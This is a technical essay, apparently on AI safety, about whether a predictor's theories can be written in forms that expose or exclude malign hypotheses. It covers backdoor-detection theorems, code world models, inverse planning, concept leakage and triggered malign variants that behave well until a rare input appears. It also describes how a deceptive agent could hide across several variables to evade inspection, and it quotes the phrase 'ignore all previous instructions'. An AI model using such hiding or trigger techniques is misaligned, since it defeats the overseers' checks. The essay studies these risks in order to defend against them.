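One advantage of a finite graph over a program is that its size roughly limits how much it can compute. Each variable is computed only once, so the limit holds as long as each mechanism is simple. A program of a few lines can run the Game of Life for 1,000 steps on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, but a graph needs a billion variables to do the same. The advantage disappears if the notation allows a template such as "the same mechanism applies every day", which would be useful in almost any theory of a process over time.

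### Limits on length, loops, time and building blocks

The protection therefore has to come from further limits. A limit on length excludes large lookup tables and makes a theory easier to read, but on its own it does not exclude the malign programs in Christiano's argument, which are dangerous because they are short.

Banning loops removes the easiest way for a short program to run for many steps. Allowing only loops with a fixed number of repetitions guarantees that the program stops, but three nested loops of a million repetitions each still take 10^18 steps. Even without loops, a short program can run for a long time. In a chain of forty functions, if the first performs a basic step twice and each later function calls the previous one twice, the last performs about a trillion steps. A designer would also have to restrict function calls and the size of numbers, since squaring a number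 forty times gives it about a trillion times as many digits.

A limit on running time handles all these cases. A cap of a million steps leaves no time for evolution to produce a civilization, however short the program. But a program within the cap could still have an agent written directly into its code, or be too complicated for anyone to understand.

The remaining option is to restrict the building blocks, for example to comparisons, weighted sums and small tables. This can exclude whole kinds of computation, but the designer has to know in advance what a good theory needs. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) notes that earlier systems using restricted languages did well on benchmarks designed together with those languages. The restriction also excludes little if one of the permitted blocks is a call to a large neural network.

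### Which classes allow a hidden trigger to be detected

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved how much such restrictions can matter. They study backdoors, which are changes that make a function misbehave on a rare input called the trigger. The functions take n bits and return 0 or 1. One example is a rule that reads 100 yes-or-no facts about a patient and approves or refuses the drug. An attacker and a defender play this game:

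1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the whole function and has to work out which case it is.

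The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose every function in the class approves exactly one patient profile. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could have f approve the trigger and f* approve some other random profile. In either case, the defender would see a function that approves one random profile, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best guaranteed chance of winning is

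max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from those labels, and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. The labeled inputs will probably miss every point that the attacker changed, so the new function lacks the backdoor. The defender repeats this and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a billion, the proof limits the chance of failure to about 15 in a million.

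This method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues found one for decision trees that needs almost no computation. In a decision tree, the answer to each yes-or-no question leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the final answer. The defender counts the questions used for an input and rejects the input if there are too many.

For example, suppose that trees have at most 1,000 leaves, that every input is equally likely and that ε is 2^(−60). On the trigger, f reaches a leaf after a questions and f* after b. The two trees also disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs, and that share can't exceed ε, so a + b is at least 60. But f rarely uses 30 or more questions, because each leaf that deep covers at most 2^(−30) of the inputs, and 1,000 such leaves cover at most about one in a million.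 The backdoored tree f* therefore almost always uses at least 30 questions on the trigger, and a defender who rejects any input that takes 30 or more is wrong about one time in a million.

The proof requires all inputs to be equally likely, which is not true of facts about real patients. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other simple classes, perhaps without this requirement.

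For circuits of polynomial size, no defender running in polynomial time can do noticeably better than guessing. This theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation rewrites circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that behave identically.

The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to compute random-looking answers. To add the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key gives the same answers on every input except the trigger, and the original answer there looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key. The attacker then builds a circuit from this key, stores the wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscates the result. If the circuit stored the right answer, it would behave exactly like the original, so obfuscation would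 make the two indistinguishable. And the defender can't tell the right stored answer from the wrong one, because both look random.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, since ε is only 2^(−n) and the VC dimension grows polynomially. The information needed to detect the trigger is in the circuit, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time.

Theories written in a general language with only a polynomial limit on running time are no easier to defend than these circuits, because a program can store any polynomial-size circuit and evaluate it gate by gate within that limit. Giving the defender the code doesn't help, because the defender in the theorem already has the whole circuit. Decision trees are defensible because the defender can tell from their structure how unusual an input is.

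It is unknown whether circuits of logarithmic depth, which lie between these two classes, are efficiently defensible. An example by Thomas Read shows why testing a circuit's parts separately may not be enough. The original formula checks whether the last two input bits are both 1, and the backdoored formula disagrees with it on a single input string. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate looks suspicious. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is almost never true, but a defender would have to know which rewriting to try.

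Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive programs and discuss where the analogy fails. The deceptive behavior would come from training rather than from an attacker with a randomly drawn trigger. Training another model to detect it is unsatisfying, because similar training produced the problem. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, which helps the defender, though it may produce tangled code. The defender may also have a record of the whole training process. The comparable information in the circuit construction is the original key, which would make the trigger easy to detect.

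### Systems that write theories as code

Researchers have built several systems that learn theories as programs, mostly to help agents plan. None was tested against malign hypotheses, but the systems show what such programs can represent and how well they predict.

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, is an early example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model writes Python functions describing how actions change the world and which outcomes earn a reward. Planning then runs this code without calling the language model again. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that WorldCoder needs relatively few interactions and can adapt to a new environment by editing its program. But it searches for a single program that explains everything, and this worked mainly in simple grid worlds.

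PoE-World replaces the single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity. For a video game, one program might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left moves the player left. The system combines their predictions as

P(next observation | history) ∝ Π pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ,

where pᵢ is the prediction of program i and θᵢ is its weight. A program that has nothing to predict about a feature gives all its values equal probability. After fitting the weights to the data, the system deletes the programs with low weights.

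Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, starting from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. PoE-World's theory had more than 4,000 lines of code and WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. On 1,000 random frames, PoE-World predicted the entire next observation correctly 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder. For individual attributes of moving objects, the figures were 76 and 58 percent. WorldCoder's theory let the player fly around the map and included bullets that don't exist in the game.

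The language model in PoE-World writes ordinary deterministic Python, and the system adds the uncertainty afterward. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that this worked better than asking the model for probabilistic programs. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), a language model instead writes the random choices into the code itself, for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings.

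Another approach is to write a new theory for every question. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people and computers short stories about sports tournaments and asked how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win the next match. Their system uses the language model Llama-3.1-70B to translate the story into formal statements, add background knowledge, list which variables depend on which, and write a probabilistic program. The system then computes the answers by rejection sampling. One program multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink.

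In the first experiment, 78 participants were given stories that stated how the variables were related. The stories in the second, which had 80 participants, left this to background knowledge. In the third, 20 participants judged stories containing new details that other people had invented, such as injuries. The programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model did alone, especially in the third experiment. These comparisons don't show whether the programs' judgments were accurate about the world.

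Code has also worked well for board and card games. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model the rules of ten games and records of five matches of each. The model wrote a simulator for each game and revised it whenever it failed a test based on the records. The simulators were correct for all five games without hidden information. For four of the five games with hidden information, the simulator predicted at least 98 percent of new transitions correctly. The gin rummy simulator reached only about 75 percent after 500 calls to the language model.

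The task was harder when the records never included the hidden cards or other players' private information. The code for a bargaining game then passed every training test, but it inferred a history consistent with the observations in only 67 percent of new cases. For gin rummy, the figure was about 10 percent. A theory of why a person types something also depends on hidden states that are never recorded, so these results may be more relevant to human data than the near-perfect scores.

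### Whether the code itself helps

In many of these comparisons, the system that writes code also gets extra tests and planning tools. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated some of these effects on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover. All the agents could run Python, but only some had to maintain their theory as a program. Scores combine how many levels an agent completes with how many actions it uses compared with first-time human players.

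| Model and reasoning effort | Theory in prose | Theory in code | Code with prompts to simplify | Code with simplification and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring code alone lowered the score in three of the four settings. Asking the agent to replace special cases with general rules, which works a little like a simplicity prior, raised the score in three. The version that also checked the program against every recorded observation always scored highest, but it used far more resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version with a prose theory completed every level, using 41 percent fewer actions than people.

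*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from code. Its agent writes its theory as a program, tests each new version against its whole history, uses the program to search for a plan, and stops acting as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 percent with this system and 58.7 percent with its usual coding tools. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games, replacing only the program with prose lowered the score from 72.9 to 58.8 percent. Removing the check against history instead lowered it to 62.3 percent.

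These results suggest that theories a computer can run and test are useful in practice. But in both studies the agent still uses a large language model to choose what to investigate and how to revise the code, so the theories may not contain all the reasoning behind its success.

### The cost in accuracy

Code can be more accurate than a neural network when the rules are precise and the inputs are already symbols. Frasch (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, reports that checked programs stayed exact over 20 simulated steps, while a trained network and a language model accumulated errors. Frasch limits this result to worlds whose dynamics someone can write down, and recommends learned models for predictions from raw pixels.

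On Montezuma's Revenge, a messier setting, PoE-World did much better than WorldCoder but still got some part of the next observation wrong 69 percent of the time. It also needed a separate program to turn the pixels into a list of objects, which its designers had to repair by hand for each game. The explicit theory helped most when data were scarce. On the Atari game Pong, PoE-World lost by an average of about 12 points after at most 3,000 training steps, while a standard neural-network learner lost by 21 points after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million.

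None of these experiments measures how much worse this format would make predictions of ordinary human writing. Wong and colleagues come closest, but their stories involve only a few athletes and a handful of variables. A theory of the typist might need thousands of facts about her language, her work and the people she writes to. A short program that left most of them out would be easy to read but would predict her messages much worse than a neural network. The designer could add a neural network to improve the predictions, but its contribution would be outside the theory that people can inspect.

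### How large a theory people can check

Inspection does find mistakes in small programs. By reading the generated code, Wong and colleagues found errors that the prose descriptions alone would not have revealed. Some programs did not average the rowers' speeds, although the written description called for an average. Others mishandled time, for example by failing to carry a shoulder injury into later matches, until the researchers supplied a library of time-related functions.

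These studies don't measure how large a theory people can check reliably. If a reader could check 200 lines an hour, PoE-World's 4,000 lines would take 20 hours and a theory of a million lines would take 5,000. Splitting the theory into small programs makes each one easier to read, but the reader still has to check their combined effect. A theory of 300 programs has 44,850 pairs that might interact, and Read's formula shows that a theory can contain an error that isn't visible in any single part.

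Automatic tests can replace some of this reading, but random tests often miss rare conditions. If a rule matters in a fraction r of random cases, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − r)^N. With 100 tests, that chance is about 8 percent for a rule that matters in 2.5 percent of cases and 99 percent for a rule that matters in one case in 10,000.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a board game where a tiebreak rule decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program that omitted the rule passed all its tests. A planner using that program won only 40 percent of its games against one that used the true rules, when a fair match would have been close to even. The language models did not discover the missing rule when given more example games.

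Testing the situations that matter worked better than adding random tests. In another game, Aguilar Martín built a program that passed 2,000 random games and then lost every real one. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the error. A designer who knew when a malign theory would mislead could run the same kind of test, but the agent in such a theory could wait for a situation that nobody thought to test.

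Wong and colleagues write a small theory for each question, which keeps every program short enough to read. But a company that asks a million questions has a million theories to check, and a reader who finds no mistake in a program must still ask whether it omits a variable that would have changed the answer.

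## Modeled agents as named variables

It is hard to predict what people write without modeling what they want. If a buyer has only the seller's word that a heater is safe, the seller's motive matters as much as the heater does. Another defense therefore gives each person or institution in a theory its own variables for beliefs, goals and statements, and lets that agent affect the rest of the theory only through the actions the theory lists for it.

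In a causal graph of the heater, the seller's statement depends directly on whether the heater is safe and whether she has a motive to call it safe. No arrow runs from her motive to the heater's safety, because wanting a sale doesn't make a heater safer. The theory predicts fires from the safety variable, so her statement can change the forecast only as evidence about safety, discounted for her likely motive. In a malign hypothesis, the agent's goal would set the forecast directly.

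### Working back from actions to goals

To treat an action as evidence, the theory has to state how an agent with given beliefs and goals would act. The standard assumption is that people choose an action more often the more valuable it seems to them:

P(a | b, g) = exp(β × V(a, b, g)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′, b, g)), summed over every available action a′.

V(a, b, g) is the value that an agent with beliefs b and goal g expects from action a, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. Suppose a seller with a motive values saying "safe" at 5 and saying "unsafe" at 0. She says "safe" 73 percent of the time if β is 0.2, and more than 99 percent if β is 1.

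Inverse planning runs this formula backwards with Bayes' rule, to infer beliefs and goals from an action:

P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(b, g).

Suppose the heater is safe with probability 0.5 and, whether or not it is safe, there is a 0.8 probability that the seller has a motive to call it safe. A seller with the motive always says "safe", and a seller without it tells the truth.

| Heater | Motive | Prior probability | What the seller says |
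|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | 0.4 | "Safe" |
| Safe | No | 0.1 | "Safe" |
| Unsafe | Yes | 0.4 | "Safe" |
| Unsafe | No | 0.1 | "Unsafe" |

The seller says "safe" with probability 0.9, and the probability that the seller says "safe" and the heater is safe is 0.5. Hearing "safe" therefore raises the probability that the heater is safe only from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A system that recorded the statement as a fact would raise that probability to 1. The same calculation raises the probability that the seller has a motive from 0.8 to about 0.89, and a user can ask about the motive separately.

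More statements help only if the sellers' motives are independent. If ten sellers with independent motives all call the heater safe, the probability that it is safe rises to about 0.90. If one company pays all ten, they share a single motive and the probability stays at 0.56. A theory that gave every seller a motive variable but left out the payments would give the wrong probability, so the theory must include all the ways an agent can act.

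### Inferring mental states automatically

Inverse planning used to require a researcher to choose the variables by hand. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice. A language model extracts the events from a story, suggests a few possible values for each mental variable, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The system then applies Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds a variable, such as a goal or a belief, or includes an earlier event.

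In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model left out her action and goal and gave a probability of 0.50 that she does, so the system added both.

Across five sets of such questions, AutoToM answered 80.9 percent correctly. GPT-4o, the language model it used for its estimates, scored 63.4 percent alone. AutoToM with hand-specified variables scored 82.7 percent. AutoToM's gain over GPT-4o was largest on a test with long descriptions of people searching for objects (75.5 against 44.0 percent) and small on a test with short stories like the florist's (86.9 against 82.4 percent). Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now. *Who Knows What* (2026), which reran AutoToM with newer models, notes that two earlier inverse-planning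 systems assumed household-style settings in which goals and beliefs are about where objects are.

AutoToM's rule for choosing variables is less reassuring when someone may be lying. It scores a model M on a question q by

U(M, q) = −H − α × (number of mental variables),

where H is the uncertainty of the answer and α is a small penalty. The score rewards confidence and brevity, not accuracy. Suppose the question is whether the seller herself believes the heater is safe. A model that takes her at her word is certain and needs no motive variable, so it scores higher than the model that correctly answers 0.56. If the language model proposed the naive version first, the system would stop there. Zhang and colleagues list a failure to recognize relevant mental variables among AutoToM's limitations.

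*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a named mental state changes predictions as it should. Each simulated pedestrian walked to one of 24 places in six categories, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed. A network estimated each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then used these estimates and the current path to predict the destination. During training, the simulator supplied the correct mental states.

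When a pedestrian was halfway along a path, the researchers replaced the pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone who wanted only one other category, such as food. This raised the predicted probability of that category by an average of 34 percentage points. Marking the destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs usually made the network less likely to predict it, but did not consistently raise the predicted probability of similar places.

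The belief estimates were right for 76.1 percent of places, but mainly because pedestrians believed most places were open. The network scored only 33.3 percent at identifying the places a pedestrian believed closed, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent that accounts for both missed closures and false alarms. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one point. So a named variable can be unreliable at detecting false beliefs, where it is most needed, and add almost nothing to a model's accuracy. The network also received a summary of the current path with no named parts, so information could affect its predictions without passing through the named variables.

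Both this experiment and the basic formula assume that people pursue their goals fairly directly. Doering and colleagues note that adversarial behavior would break the link between intentions and actions. A clever seller might admit to a scratch on the heater to make her claim about safety sound more candid. To interpret that admission, the theory has to model her reasoning about the buyer's reasoning.

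*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives a more benign example. Zoe meets Ali at a bar, infers where he probably works, and picks a bar near that office the next day in the hope of meeting him again. A single Bayesian network (a graph of variables with fixed probabilities) cannot represent this, because Zoe's choice depends on an inference she makes herself. Her belief variable needs a small inference program inside it. A format that can represent strategic people therefore has to allow a single named variable to contain a good deal of computation.

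### Separating what is true from what someone wrote

Bengio's Scientist AI applies the distinction between the heater and the seller to all of its training data. It rewrites each piece of text in one of two forms, a procedure called a "truthification pipeline" in Bengio's talk and epistemic contextualization in the later paper. The factual form, "X is true", covers direct measurements, program output and proven theorems. Nearly everything else takes the form "someone wrote X", with the source, place and date attached.

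The sentence "this heater is safe" on a shop's website would become "the shop's website stated in March that this heater is safe", which is true even if the heater is dangerous. The procedure also handles text that makes no claim about the world. For example, "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, would become "Yoshua said hello", which can be true or false.

Few subjects outside mathematics and the sciences have many verified facts, so a network might get little training on the factual form. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system's explanation of why someone asserted X to include the variable "X is true". To predict the shop's statement, the system has to assign a probability to the heater being safe, and it can weigh that against other causes, such as the shop's wish to sell it.

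In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of people who claim that the Earth is flat. Even many such claims need not persuade the system, because the group sharing a false belief explains them better and fits everything else known about the planet.

A user can then ask whether the seller will say the heater is safe, which has probability 0.9 in the example, or whether the heater is safe, which has probability 0.5 before she speaks and 0.56 afterward. Bengio argues that an ordinary language model can answer only the first kind of question, because it learned to continue text as a person would, and people deceive. The second kind is meant to produce the system's own estimate instead of what a person would say.

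The two forms may also protect against planted instructions. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote, not as a command.

All this depends on sorting the text correctly, because a claim mistakenly filed as a fact gets a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. Bengio and colleagues file doubtful text as statements rather than facts by default, and they recommend checks for suspicious records. They specify what the sorting must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm.

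Deciding which statements count as fact also takes judgment. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while Bengio and colleagues classify communicated scientific theories as claims, so that the system can doubt the current consensus. Labeling too many statements as fact builds the labeler's mistakes into the system, but labeling too few leaves it with hardly any direct examples of what the factual form means.

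### Whether a name fixes a meaning

Scientist AI's network takes the words "the heater is safe" as input and computes a probability from them, whereas the labels in an ordinary causal graph don't affect its calculations. That probability still depends on training, and nobody can observe most of the variables that matter. According to Bengio and colleagues, the system can only infer people's intentions and beliefs.

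Suppose five reviewers each judge the same 1,000 heaters, and all five misjudge the same 50 because they rely on the same flawed manual. If the variable called "the heater is safe" actually means "reviewers approve of the heater", it predicts all 5,000 verdicts. If it means that the heater is in fact safe, it gets 250 of them wrong, unless the theory adds another variable for the flaw in the manual. Fire records could distinguish the two meanings, but only for those 50 heaters, and only once people have used them for long enough.

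Bengio and colleagues answer that a variable gets its meaning from everything it helps explain. The statement "the heater is safe" is related to paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and it describes both the hidden fact and the content of people's claims. One shared meaning compresses all these records best, so a hidden second meaning would need a longer description and have to make up for it with better predictions. The argument is plausible where measurements are plentiful. It is weaker for questions such as whether a supplier is bluffing, where almost all the evidence is what people wrote.

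Bengio named this one when someone asked after his talk which part of the program might prove hardest. He has arguments that the meanings of latent variables should not drift, but said he "can't completely rule out" that they will. He suggested testing whether the meanings of the system's variables match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them.

That test would catch a variable whose meaning had drifted to something bizarre, but it would probably miss a drift from "true" to "what people would say is true", because by Bengio's own account the ordinary model answers as people would. The paper proposes further tests, such as checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and comparing factual questions with questions about what someone claimed. But reviewers' approval also stays the same under translation, so a variable that tracked approval could pass many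 of these tests. The most informative cases would be those where reviewers were wrong and somebody later measured the truth.

Even correct answers would not show that the network is reporting its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the agent's best guess, which is not always true. A network might work out that a heater will catch fire, use this to predict the insurance claim, and still give the reviewers' opinion when asked whether the heater is safe. This is the human simulator from ARC's diamond example, with its answers labeled as factual.

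### Leakage through named variables

Researchers have studied a similar problem in concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate named concepts, such as "increased tremors", and then predict the answer, such as a diagnosis, from those estimates alone. Information leaks when the estimates encode more than the named concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then used those two estimates to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

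The first network finished training before the second one started, so nothing had rewarded it for passing on extra information. But its estimates were decimal numbers that varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use those variations. If a system reports a seller's motive as 0.812, the first decimal place could encode the motive and the other two any number from 0 to 99.

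In another experiment, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had named variables for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Someone who knew the true values of the two named facts could reach 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third fact in the variables named after the other two. A theory with no variable for a seller's motive could likewise encode the motive in the variable named "the heater is safe".

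The obvious remedies did not fully work. When the researchers added an unnamed variable for the missing fact, the variable didn't reliably capture it. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated left other statistical connections between them. Rounding every estimate to yes or no removes the spare digits, but even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than expected.

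Later work explains why ordinary tests of accuracy don't reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a classifier that used the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team. Concepts can leak even when they are accurate, and leakage doesn't make the model's answers worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that models that represent each concept with a list of numbers tend to leak more than models that use a single number.

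*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by their leakage, which is how much more information a concept's estimated value carries about the answer than its true value does. In a single training run of each, the standard design scored 0.052, the design with lists of numbers 0.098, and a probabilistic design 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the named variables play no part in the answer.

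Leakage can be avoided, at least in simple image tasks. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an older one leaked strongly because its last stage took the concepts as continuous numbers.

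Scientist AI has some protection because its explanations use statements that are either true or false, which leaves no spare digits to carry extra information. But Bengio and colleagues also want to train the explanations to improve the final prediction, so that the prediction depends on them. This resembles the joint training that led Mahinpei's model to encode a third fact in two named variables. The shuffling test would be hard to apply because it needs correct labels to shuffle, and nobody has those for people's motives.

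### Agents spread over several variables

Leakage also suggests how a theory could contain an agent without any variable named after it. Suppose a theory of heaters includes the variables "the shop was busy" and "the reviewer was in a hurry", each true half the time and independent of the other. Exactly one of them is true whenever nobody will check the forecast, and a mechanism called "seasonal adjustment" lowers the forecast chance of a fire in just those cases.

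Neither variable alone is correlated with the forecast or the checks, so someone who examined them one at a time would find nothing. Examining pairs would reveal this rule, but the theory could use three variables instead, and 1,000 variables form about 166 million sets of three.

Two variables and a rule are too few to make an agent. A planner spread out like this would need many more, and a prior that favors short theories would penalize all of them. Bengio and colleagues would add that the misleading names also take up space, because the network has to store a second meaning for "the shop was busy" next to the ordinary one. The second meaning may take little space if it applies in only a few situations.

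Their main reply is that, as with errors, isolated drift does little harm and drift coordinated enough to cause a disaster should be rare. This argument is reasonable for accidents but less convincing if the coordination comes from a planner that is part of the best explanation of the data. As with the cellular automaton, asking the system for its explanations might not reveal such a planner, because no variable represents it.

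## Whether a class that explains human data must contain malign agents

Named variables, readable formats and time penalties are meant to expose malign hypotheses or penalize them. A simpler defense would be to choose a hypothesis class that contains none. However, there is a general argument that any class rich enough to predict people well also contains hypotheses that predict them well for a while and then mislead. If so, this defense is impossible for a system that learns from human behavior.

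### The argument from richness

The argument has three premises:

1. Human data reflect goal-directed choices. The typist writes "this is our final offer" because she wants a lower price.
2. Predicting such data well requires computing something like those choices.
3. If a class can compute them and can also branch on a condition, it contains a variant of each good hypothesis that behaves well until a trigger appears.

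Such a variant starts from the best honest hypothesis about the typist, which already contains a planner that takes her goals and works out what she would write. The variant adds a trigger, such as "the message mentions a server password", and a second goal for the planner. It makes the same predictions as the honest hypothesis until the trigger appears, and from then on its output serves the second goal.

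### How much weight the variants get

Suppose the honest hypothesis is ℓ bits long, the branch and the second goal take c more bits, and a description of the trigger t takes |t| bits. Under a simplicity prior, the variant's weight is 2^(−(ℓ + c + |t|)). If no trigger's description is the beginning of another's, the terms 2^(−|t|) add up to at most one. The variants for all possible triggers therefore have a total weight of at most

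2^(−(ℓ + c)) = 2^(−c) × the weight of the honest hypothesis.

With c = 20, that is about one millionth of the honest hypothesis's weight. To cover every possible goal as well, c should count only the bits that all the variants need, so the total may be somewhat higher.

A variant matches the honest hypothesis until its trigger appears, as does the hypothesis in which the typist eventually orders a bank transfer. Data without the trigger therefore never change this ratio, even if they include a billion ordinary messages.

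The least certain number here is c. People behave differently when nobody is watching, so a good hypothesis about an office may already contain code for an employee who works honestly until the manager leaves, and a variant could reuse that code. If this reduced c to 5 bits, the variants could have up to 3 percent of the honest hypothesis's weight.

### Classes too simple to contain them

A designer could try to avoid the conclusion by choosing a class for which one of the premises fails. For example, temperature records contain few human choices, though nearly all text contains many.

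Coarse statistical models can sometimes predict people without computing their choices. A supermarket can forecast Saturday's milk sales from earlier Saturdays without modeling why people buy milk. Coarse models work less well for individuals. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves each turn and always picks one of the best three at random. A coarse model that treats all legal moves alike gives the actual move a probability of 1/30, while a model that identifies the best three gives it 1/3. The better model gains a factor of ten with every move, or about 133 bits over a 40-move game. Even if it is 10,000 bits longer, it overtakes the coarse model after 76 games.

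The better model might use stored patterns instead of searching ahead, but it still has to distinguish good moves from bad ones, and a variant could use that ability for another purpose. Allowing only coarse models would exclude both the better model and the variant, but would make predictions much worse.

Predictors in other classes can't easily make an exception for one rare input. Suppose a predictor adds up weights for facts about a message and answers "regards" if the total passes a threshold. Changing its answer for one rare message means changing a weight, which can also change its answers for other messages that share that fact. But this predictor can't represent the typist who signs off with "regards" when exactly one of two things is true, because it can get at most three of the four combinations right. Decision trees can represent her rule, but they can also contain a rare trigger.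 The proof that a defender can detect backdoors in small trees assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of real messages. How accurately small trees could predict ordinary writing is a separate question.

A finite class helps only if it is small enough to check. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, which is finite but easily enough to include networks with triggers. People could check 1,000 hypotheses one by one, but picking one of them takes only 10 bits, so the learner could get at most 10 bits of information about the typist from her messages, however many it read.

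For rich human data, it is therefore hard to avoid the premises without losing accuracy. This argument is about known kinds of classes and is not a theorem, so someone might find a class that can represent human exceptions but heavily penalizes harmful ones.

### The claim that malign hypotheses are shorter

The triggered variants above each add something to an honest hypothesis, so they always have less prior weight than it does. Christiano's argument about simulated civilizations makes the stronger claim that a malign hypothesis could outweigh the honest one because its agents locate the data in fewer bits. The 2^(−c) bound doesn't apply to such hypotheses, since they aren't built by adding to the honest program.

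Cohen and Christiano debated this in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Cohen expected the malign hypothesis to be longer than one that only computes the truth, because it must also decide when to depart from the truth.

Christiano replied that part of a program, written out in full, can be longer than the program itself. A short program can run X and then run whatever X prints, where X searches for a good model of the typist and prints one much longer than itself. To get the model without X, we would have to write it out in full. We could try to replace X with an equally short search that has no goals of its own, but Christiano considers this the hard part. If it always worked, we could just use the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* also points out.

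Christiano wouldn't be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the honest one needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. That difference is only one part in ten billion of the model's length, but it would give the malign model 2^100 times as much weight.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer the claim about locating data. The agents don't know which world they are supposed to imitate, so they pick at random among important and exploitable worlds. A predictor could instead use the hypothesis "these data come from a random important and exploitable world", which has the same distribution and no agents. Both hypotheses need the same number of bits to pick out our world and the typist's keyboard within it. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with agents were simpler, we should also believe that such beings are producing our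 own experiences.

Their point about location seems right, and it removes much of the intuitive appeal of Christiano's argument, but it doesn't settle which hypothesis is shorter. The hypothesis without agents has to define "important and exploitable" in its own code, whereas agents who want influence can work out what is important. To settle the question, we would have to compare the length of that definition with the length of a program for a universe that produces such agents, and nobody can calculate either.

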